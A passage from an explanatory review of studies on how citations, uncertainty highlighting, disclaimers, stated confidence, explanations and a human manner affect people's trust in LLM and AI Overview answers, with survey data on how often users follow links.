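In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask ChatGPT any ten questions and showed each person answers with zero, one or five citations. Some people got citations relevant to the answer, while others got web addresses picked at random from earlier participants' questions. Citations raised trust, but five raised it no more than one did. Random citations earned less trust than relevant ones, but Ding and colleagues report that they still raised trust compared with no citations.

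Participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers, or 9.8%. That figure may overstate the checking, because people could see a citation's web address by resting the mouse on it. People gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. Checking may have exposed problems, or people may have checked the answers they already doubted. This study did not measure discrimination either.

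For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions and prepared answers, some right and some wrong, with or without clickable sources. Sources made people rely more on the right answers and less on the wrong ones.

These participants were asked to find the correct answer, whereas Li and Aral's only had to give their opinion of a response. Links can help people who want to check, but few Google users open them, so the benefit in ordinary use is probably much smaller.

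### Expressed uncertainty and disclaimers

A product can colour the words that the model was less sure about. In Li and Aral's experiment, this lowered trust by 0.16 points, more than links had raised it. Trust fell even when the product also highlighted passages the model was confident about, but it fell further when only the uncertain passages were marked. People also spent about five seconds less on each answer, so the colours do not seem to have prompted careful reading.

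In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested whether such signals help people decide when to follow advice. Their 400 participants answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, some of it bad, and answered again. Some received the advice with uncertain words highlighted, some with a disclaimer, and some without the answer stated directly, so they had to work it out from the reasoning.

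All three changes made people less likely to follow bad advice, but generally less likely to follow good advice too. The disclaimer helped people tell good advice from bad on the logic questions but not on the jar questions. This is weak evidence that it works, because there were only two questions of each kind. Leaving out the direct answer helped people stick with their own judgment when it was better, but made them take much longer. Bo and colleagues also found that some people became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice.

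A model can also state how confident it is, but that can make people overconfident. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) had 1,364 participants, some of whom answered questions before and after seeing a model's answers:

| What people saw | Accuracy before and after | Confidence before and after |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer | 63.0% → 69.0% | 66.7% → 77.7% |
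| The answer and the model's confidence | 62.4% → 69.9% | 68.5% → 84.5% |

The model's answers made people more accurate, but their confidence rose more than their accuracy. In the second group, the gap between the two grew from about 6 points to 15. Better confidence scores might not be enough either. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a study in which scores brought people's trust closer to the system's reliability but did not improve their decisions. If ten answers each have a score of 80% and two are wrong, people can't tell from the scores which two.

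The evidence on standard disclaimers is thinner. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short passages of advice with a disclaimer at the top, at the bottom in plain or bold type, or not at all. Placement did not significantly affect how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. That measure is doubtful, because people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.23 to 3.40 among those who saw one. In written comments, some participants trusted the answer more because they took a warning about AI errors as a sign of honesty. The study did not test whether disclaimers helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

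### Length, fluency and a human manner

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, some answers also came with an explanation of why they were correct. The explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, as in the second row of the invented example. People relied less on wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, so at least some participants were reading closely. Because the explanations added both length and supporting details, we can't tell from this experiment how much of the effect came from each.

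In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), 115 people talked to chatbots that varied in friendliness, competence and empathy. People placed more trust in chatbots that were warm, seemed to understand their point of view, or were more competent. Competence here combined capability with coherence, so that result is only indirect evidence about how fluency affects trust.

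First-person wording probably helps make a chatbot's manner seem human, but Kadambi and colleagues did not vary it separately. They measured how people saw the chatbots but did not test whether people could spot a false answer. A friendly tone does not show that an answer is accurate, so any trust it adds probably applies to right and wrong answers alike.

### What people say about following links

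People say they follow links more often than the observed figures suggest. Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in the UK for the AOP, a trade body for online publishers. In the survey, 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for AI Mode (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*).

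The 34% who said they would click at least one link is far above the 1% of visits in which the panel's users clicked a cited source. The first figure counts people and the second counts visits, and they come from different countries. Even so, what people say they would click is a poor guide to how often they do. The AOP has an interest in the subject because its members lose money when readers stay on Google or ChatGPT, but overstating how often people click would not help its case.

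Reeves (2026), in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*, reports that over 90% of respondents in the same survey trusted an answer that cited a source they completely trusted, compared with about 10% when they completely distrusted the source. People can judge a familiar name at a glance but have to open a link to learn that the page is irrelevant, which may be why bad links did little harm in the experiments. A respected name could therefore be especially misleading when the cited article does not support the claim.

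Reeves says many users stopped at the answer, some because it seemed sufficient and others because they asked a follow-up question instead. Accepting an answer that may be wrong can be reasonable. If one answer in ten is wrong, and a check takes a minute and always finds the error, a person spends ten minutes on average for each error caught. Few people would do that to settle an argument about a film, though they should before changing a dose of medicine.

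### When a summary helps

The right comparison for a summary is what the person would otherwise have read, which may be worse. In the study of confidence, people who saw a model's answers became about 6 percentage points more accurate. Given Xu and colleagues' findings on source quality, a person who would have clicked on a forum post halfway down the page may well be better off with the Overview.

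Summaries can also save time, although Agarwal and Sen found no improvement in how easy people thought it was to find information. People might save a few seconds per search, but that may be too little to remember in a survey two weeks later.

Answers that benefit each user may harm the pages that retrieval depends on. Xu and colleagues cite a study estimating that AI Overviews reduced visits to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%. They also found advertising on at least half of the pages that Overviews cite, and those pages earn no advertising revenue from people who don't visit them.
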